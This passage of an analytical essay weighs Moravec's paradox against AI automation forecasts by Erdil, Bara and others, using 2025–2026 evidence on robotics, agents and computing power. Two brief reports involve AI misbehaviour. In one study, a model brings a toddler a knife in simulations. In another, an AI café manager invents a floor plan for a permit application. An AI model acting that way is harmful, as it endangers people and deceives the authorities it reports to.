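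Driving is a problem for the heuristic. It demands constant perception and control, animals have steered past moving obstacles for hundreds of millions of years, and most adults learn to drive competently. By both evolutionary age and performance variance, it should be automated late. Yet Anthropic finds driving jobs highly exposed to robots that are already available, and driverless taxis carry passengers. Driving may be easier to automate than plumbing because a car has only a few controls, never has to grip anything, and can record huge amounts of data while people drive it. Erdil's full rule allows for data, but his warning about jobs with high demands on perception would have put taxi drivers in the wrong group.

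The word "exposure" can easily mislead. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) places construction and farming among the jobs most exposed to robots, while Schaal's index places them among the least exposed to AI. These rankings don't conflict, because the robotics index measures where robots could affect work if they had the necessary abilities. It therefore mostly identifies physical jobs and doesn't show whether robots will gain those abilities early or late.

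The most direct recent evidence for Moravec's original observation comes from *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), which tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models almost always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they had to control a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate is weak evidence of how the models would perform in ordinary use. But each model had the same general knowledge in both versions, which makes this a cleaner comparison than one between a chess program and a robot arm.

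Progress is nevertheless fast. In August 2025, Anthropic asked employees who weren't roboticists to carry out tasks with a robot dog. Its best model at the time couldn't do them alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) found in *Project Fetch* that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at everything the teams had completed. They add that language models are still far from solving robotics. At least part of the improvement was in software work, such as connecting to the robot, which Erdil would have expected AI to automate early.

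### Could robotics have its 2012?

Narayanan warns against taking comfort from the slow progress of robotics. People cited computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox until its breakthrough. Someone who had looked only at the record up to 2011 would have expected vision to stay hard, and the same expectation about robotics could be wrong now.

Some recent results look like the start of such a change. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that general-purpose models, not built specifically for robots, have begun to control them well. Google's Argon taught a humanoid to play cornhole, a beanbag-throwing game, and OpenAI's Astra beat the best specialised robot models at handling objects. In vision, too, a general method overtook systems that specialists had designed by hand.

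There are two reasons to expect slower change this time. Robots have no equivalent of the internet's supply of text and photographs, and somebody has to build each robot, whereas a better vision program costs almost nothing to copy. Anthropic estimates that each year robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was still beyond them. A steady average can't rule out a jump. Narayanan claims only that nobody can exclude a breakthrough, and the evidence supports him. That possibility also limits how much reassurance a plumber can take from Erdil's list, which gives an order but not the time between items.

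### What AI can do and what employers automate

Whether employers automate physical work depends heavily on price as well as on what machines can do. Anthropic finds that robots are cost-competitive with people for just 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. 최 puts the past rate at about 3% a year, which would make robots about 70% cheaper after 40 years. A sudden 20% price cut would raise the share only to 0.8%.

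A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished work, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Packing is much closer to being worth automating because robots can do 97% of the tasks. An employer may therefore automate a dull job that robots can do almost entirely before one that looks harder, even if robots excel at its central task.

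Price also makes Erdil's forecast harder to test. If robots became as good at plumbing tomorrow as language models are at programming, employers would still automate programming first, because they would have to buy the robots, while a programmer can start using a new model as soon as it is released. If plumbers keep their jobs for another twenty years, that alone will not show that evolution made plumbing difficult for machines.

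Employers' use of AI lags behind its abilities in office work as well, though by less. Anthropic analyzed its own usage data and found that language models could in theory help with 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, while Claude covered 33%. The gap overstates the delay, because people also use other companies' models. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by surveying a representative sample of US workers. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow": people use generative AI in many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. Exposure scores explained some of the variation in adoption between occupations and tasks, but far from all of it.

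These figures support Narayanan's claim that deployment takes much longer than invention. He compares AI with electricity, which took 40 years to replace steam power in factories, and with Waymo's driverless cars, which the company began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. The Waymo example is less clear, because for much of that time the cars weren't good enough to work without a driver. Part of the delay came from slow progress on a hard perceptual task, as Moravec would have expected, rather than from slow deployment.

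When employers choose which workers to replace within a job, seniority may matter more than the kind of work. Since 2024 employers have hired fewer people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. Junior roles have also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. Schaal suggests that experienced workers are safer because they have tacit knowledge that AI lacks. If so, junior and senior programmers could face very different prospects, even though evolution did equally little to prepare either group for programming.

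## How the paradox is used to estimate dates

Moravec's paradox ranks tasks but gives no dates, so forecasters combine the ranking with guesses about how much computing power each kind of work needs and how fast that power is growing. Erdil did this twice in the spring of 2025, starting from the same view of the brain both times. In March he argued that people who judge AI by its current abilities will underestimate it, and in April that most people in his field expected full automation too soon.

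### The brain as proof that it can be done

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do passably, but fails for tasks it can't do at all. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that reaching it would take another century or longer. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a magazine table of what AI could do, which didn't include programming, mathematics or image generation.

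Erdil mainly criticized the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and that doing so would cut their costs by about 15%. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for what he calls "LLMs, but better", but it leaves out every task that AI will learn to do during the decade.

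For those tasks Erdil starts from the brain, and again concludes that AI developers lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one, and he uses thermodynamic limits to argue that its search took much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP. AI developers had used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP by early 2025. He has no good way to tell where in the remaining range the compute needed to find the right algorithm falls, so he gives each order of magnitude an equal chance.

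Erdil expected developers' total to grow about 1000-fold, or three orders of magnitude, by the end of the decade. There are 15 orders of magnitude between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, and 19 between 10²⁶ and 10⁴⁵, so the chance of finding the algorithm is between 3/19 and 3/15, or 16 to 20%. He takes 20% and halves it in case his model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He adds that the true figure should be higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the AI.

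The result depends heavily on 10⁴⁵, which is a ceiling rather than an estimate. If the ceiling were 10³⁸, the same three orders of magnitude would give 25 to 38% before halving.

The calculation also supports a slow forecast. Half of the range is 7.5 to 9.5 orders of magnitude, which would take developers about 13 to 16 years at three orders every five years, even without Erdil's discount or any slowdown in spending. A forecaster could therefore use the same assumptions to warn about 2030 or to defend a date around 2040.

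### A shrinking speed advantage

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median timeline of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, meaning all the work that people could do from home. In other words, he thought it was as likely as not to happen within about 20 years. He gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten.

Erdil uses the paradox to predict how fast AI will work compared with people. By his figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at tasks such as those of OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. He argues that the lead shrinks as machines take on tasks the brain evolved to do well. By the time AI can do the last remaining remote jobs, he expects it to work at roughly human speed and to need at least as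 much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces.

Three examples are weak evidence of a trend. When Erdil wrote, engineers had also been speeding up computer arithmetic for more than seventy years and agents for only a year or so, so part of the decline may just reflect how new agents were.

To turn this into a date, Erdil extended the trend in chip prices by 20 years, which gives 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year, or about 10²⁶ FLOP/s. Data centres would have about twelve times the computing power of eight billion brains, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each total 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips together provided about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, the equivalent of four million brains.

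But eight billion brains is a poor threshold for remote work, because it includes children, farmers and people who are asleep. If a billion people each spent 2,000 hours a year on work that could be done remotely, their brains would together use about 2 × 10²³ FLOP/s for it, averaged over the year. That is about 1/35 of the figure for eight billion brains.

The growth rate matters just as much. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin cites Epoch AI's finding that global AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. At that pace, starting from Erdil's figure for 2024, capacity would reach the billion remote workers in 2028 and all eight billion brains in 2031. Growth may slow before then. Wiblin notes that the number of machines that print the chips is growing by only about 20% a year. Enough computing power would remove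 Erdil's reason for expecting a long wait for hardware, but it wouldn't produce the missing algorithms by itself.

Erdil also checked his claim against revenue. In early 2025 the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 chip or equivalent, which was close to world output per person and hadn't grown since ChatGPT's release. He saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise before AI had automated much of the economy. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was on pace to grow eightfold in a year, while the world's supply of AI computing power was only tripling. The rent for an H100 had risen 50% since December. The two companies may have taken business and chips from others, but revenue per chip has probably gone up.

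Some readers objected that Erdil should not have counted average costs at all. A company can pay extra to run AI much faster, and it will do so first where speed and rare expertise are most valuable. A modest number of very fast AI researchers could accelerate progress years before anyone could afford to replace the average remote worker. The argument about cost seems right to me, but the size of the effect depends on what research needs besides fast researchers.

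Erdil thinks software progress also depends on experiments, which require chips and real-world data that extra thinking can't replace. He gave about a 10% chance that software progress would speed up tenfold within a decade without much more hardware, and admitted that his arguments for this view "are not very strong".

He had another reason for expecting a long wait that also doesn't depend on the paradox. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past rate, it would take seven or eight years to match the world's total wages for remote work, about $20 trillion a year. He expected the growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

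### Ninety-two years for physical work

A much longer forecast comes from Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, who added the paradox to a model of economic growth by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In Bara's numerical example, AI can take over a kind of work once the available computing power Q reaches αL, where L is the hours of human work and α is the computation needed to replace one hour. If Q starts at Q₀ and grows at a continuous rate g, the wait is

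t = ln(αL ÷ Q₀) ÷ g

Bara sets α at 10¹⁴ FLOP for cognitive work and 10²¹ for physical work, L at a billion hours a year, Q₀ at 10²² FLOP a year and g at 0.2, or about 22% growth a year. Cognitive work then needs ten times the starting capacity, which takes 11.5 years to reach. Physical work needs 100 million times the starting capacity, which takes 92 years.

The 80 years between the two dates equal ln(10⁷) ÷ 0.2. Bara assumes the gap of seven orders of magnitude and describes the parameters as rough estimates. The example keeps α fixed, so better robot software never makes physical work easier to automate. If computing power doubles every seven months, as Epoch AI measured, g is about 1.19 and the waits fall to 1.9 and 15.5 years.

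Bara's example also makes the world's AI capacity 32 million times too small, because it uses 10²² FLOP per year where the introduction gives 10²² FLOP per second. An error in the other direction partly offsets this, since a billion hours is a year's work for only half a million full-time employees. The table shows the results with capacity counted per second, and then with three billion workers, roughly the world's workforce.

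| Starting figures | Growth in computing power | Cognitive work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bara's | 22% a year | 11.5 years | 92 years |
| Bara's | Doubles every 7 months | 1.9 years | 15.5 years |
| Capacity per second | 22% a year | Already possible | 5.8 years |
| Capacity per second, three billion workers | 22% a year | Already possible | 49 years |
| Capacity per second, three billion workers | Doubles every 7 months | Already possible | 8.3 years |

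With the units corrected, the calculation implies that AI could have taken over all cognitive work in 2025, which plainly wasn't true. Either cognitive work needs far more computing power than assumed, or computing power wasn't the main obstacle.

Erdil's 2024 essay does not contain the estimate Bara attributes to it, that robots need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for tasks such as handling objects. Its closest figure is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the entire human brain, which does much more than control a body. A robot that needed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would use at least 100 times as much as the brain, and according to Erdil's theory, better algorithms could eventually eliminate the difference.

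### Agency as an old skill

Erdil's own doubts about fast progress were less about robots than about agency, the ability to carry out a plan over many steps and adapt it when circumstances change. In their Epoch AI podcast, Erdil and Barnett discussed why models that excelled at mathematics had so little effect on the economy. Erdil answered that most jobs depend on doing fairly simple things competently, one after another. Nearly everyone can do that, so by his variance rule evolution has probably optimised it, and it should be hard to automate.

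His example was Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. The model had been trained on countless walkthroughs and could have told a stuck player what to do, yet it needed about 72 hours to get out of Mt Moon, a cave. Another example was a puzzle with numbered files, one of which holds a password. The model is told that if a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers, and that opening a file costs a dollar. The password therefore has to be in the last file, but reasoning models opened files at random until they found it.

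These failures were real, but the evolutionary explanation is hard to reconcile with Erdil's earlier view that senior management should be easy for AI. A manager's work consists largely of making and changing plans. He could say that everyone has basic agency but few people have the kind needed to run a company. The variance rule would then imply that AI should learn to run a company before it learns to do simple errands.

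Barnett replied with a trend of his own. AI mastered game-playing in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematics in the mid-2020s. If only three or four such domains remained, AI might master them all in 10 to 15 years. Erdil answered that developers had increased computing power by about nine orders of magnitude while AI mastered those three domains, or about three orders per domain, and couldn't keep up that pace. He expected roughly three more orders by 2030, which fits his guess that AI would master one more domain by then, though probably not agency. He also doubted that anyone could count the remaining domains, because new obstacles become visible only after AI has overcome the old ones.

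Later evidence suggests that AI may not automate domains one at a time. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations to measure how well AI did text-based tasks from real jobs. They found gradual improvement across many tasks at once. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They project success rates of 88 to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, though only at minimally sufficient quality.

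### Erdil's test, applied to 2026

Erdil told Barnett that he would change his mind if he saw a clear, rapid trend on a measure of agency he could trust, or if models suddenly became much better at Pokémon. He would be more impressed if they succeeded at games whose walkthroughs were not in their training data.

In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after months of play. In June, the newer Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the same game, in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is about how long a typical ten-year-old would need. The evidence on unfamiliar games was weaker. In one project, agents with specialised software won 6 of 10 games of Slay the Spire 2 at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a harder setting.

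Cotra's comparison is also relevant to Erdil's claim that agents will need as much computing power as a brain. She estimates that a leading model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token, or word fragment, it produces. Even at 100 tokens a second, that would be 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a twenty-fifth of Erdil's figure for a brain. This result is the opposite of what Erdil expected, though the comparison leaves out the computing used to train the model and Pokémon is only one task.

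METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that models complete half the time, based on how long a human professional would take. Wiblin says this time horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months afterwards. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours, and METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test them.

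Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two software projects on which AI agents, working almost alone, did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. One of the programs beat, or came close to beating, a large closed-source program in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. A person wrote the initial instructions in an hour or two, but the agents needed reminders to keep going and wrote low-quality code.

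It is less obvious how much agency such projects require. Redwood Research's explanation is that an AI can write its own tests and keep fixing the program until it passes them. A bad decision delays the project but rarely ruins it. On software tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas, the estimated time horizon in March 2026 was between a month and several years. Judgement was improving much more slowly, and it was the biggest obstacle in an attempt to automate safety research with the same system.

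Wiblin's examples of messier work support the same conclusion. Claude Fable 5 completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time on AA-Briefcase, a test built around a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files. In Stockholm, an AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity for a café, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs when the kitchen had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many human owners also lose money on a new café, and models from a year or two earlier would have lost track of the task. Wiblin regrets that nobody has a measure of whether AI is improving faster at tidy or messy work.

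AI has passed Erdil's test in software and in a familiar game. It is also improving in other areas, but nobody has measured the clear, rapid trend he asked for there.

### A median that keeps moving

Erdil has acknowledged errors in his forecasts. He said in the podcast that he had expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to approach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2023 he also thought that in a decade the leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year. Wiblin says Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $47 billion a year by May 2026.

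In November 2023 Erdil's median for automating all remote jobs was 40 years away, or about 2063. He later cut it to 30 years, saying in a comment that revenue had surprised him most. He didn't cut it further because progress in agency remained "fairly 'on trend'". In the April 2025 essay he cut it to about 20 years, or 2045. By November 2026 his median for "full automation" was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). If that includes physical work, his forecast has changed by more than the difference in dates, because the earlier medians covered only remote jobs.

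Barnett had asked Erdil why, if every revision shortened his forecast, he didn't make the whole correction at once. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised it often enough to suspect a bias, but he has since shortened it again. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had also underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

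People with much shorter timelines also revised their forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were forecasting that milestone from trends in time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Erdil accepts extrapolation in cases like this one, because AI can already program.

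Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, told Patel there was a 10 to 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself on a fixed supply of chips within three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and robots would fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating the games would satisfy the harder half of his test for agency, and folding the laundry would be a modest success at sensorimotor skill. Both would come some 13 years before his median date for full automation.
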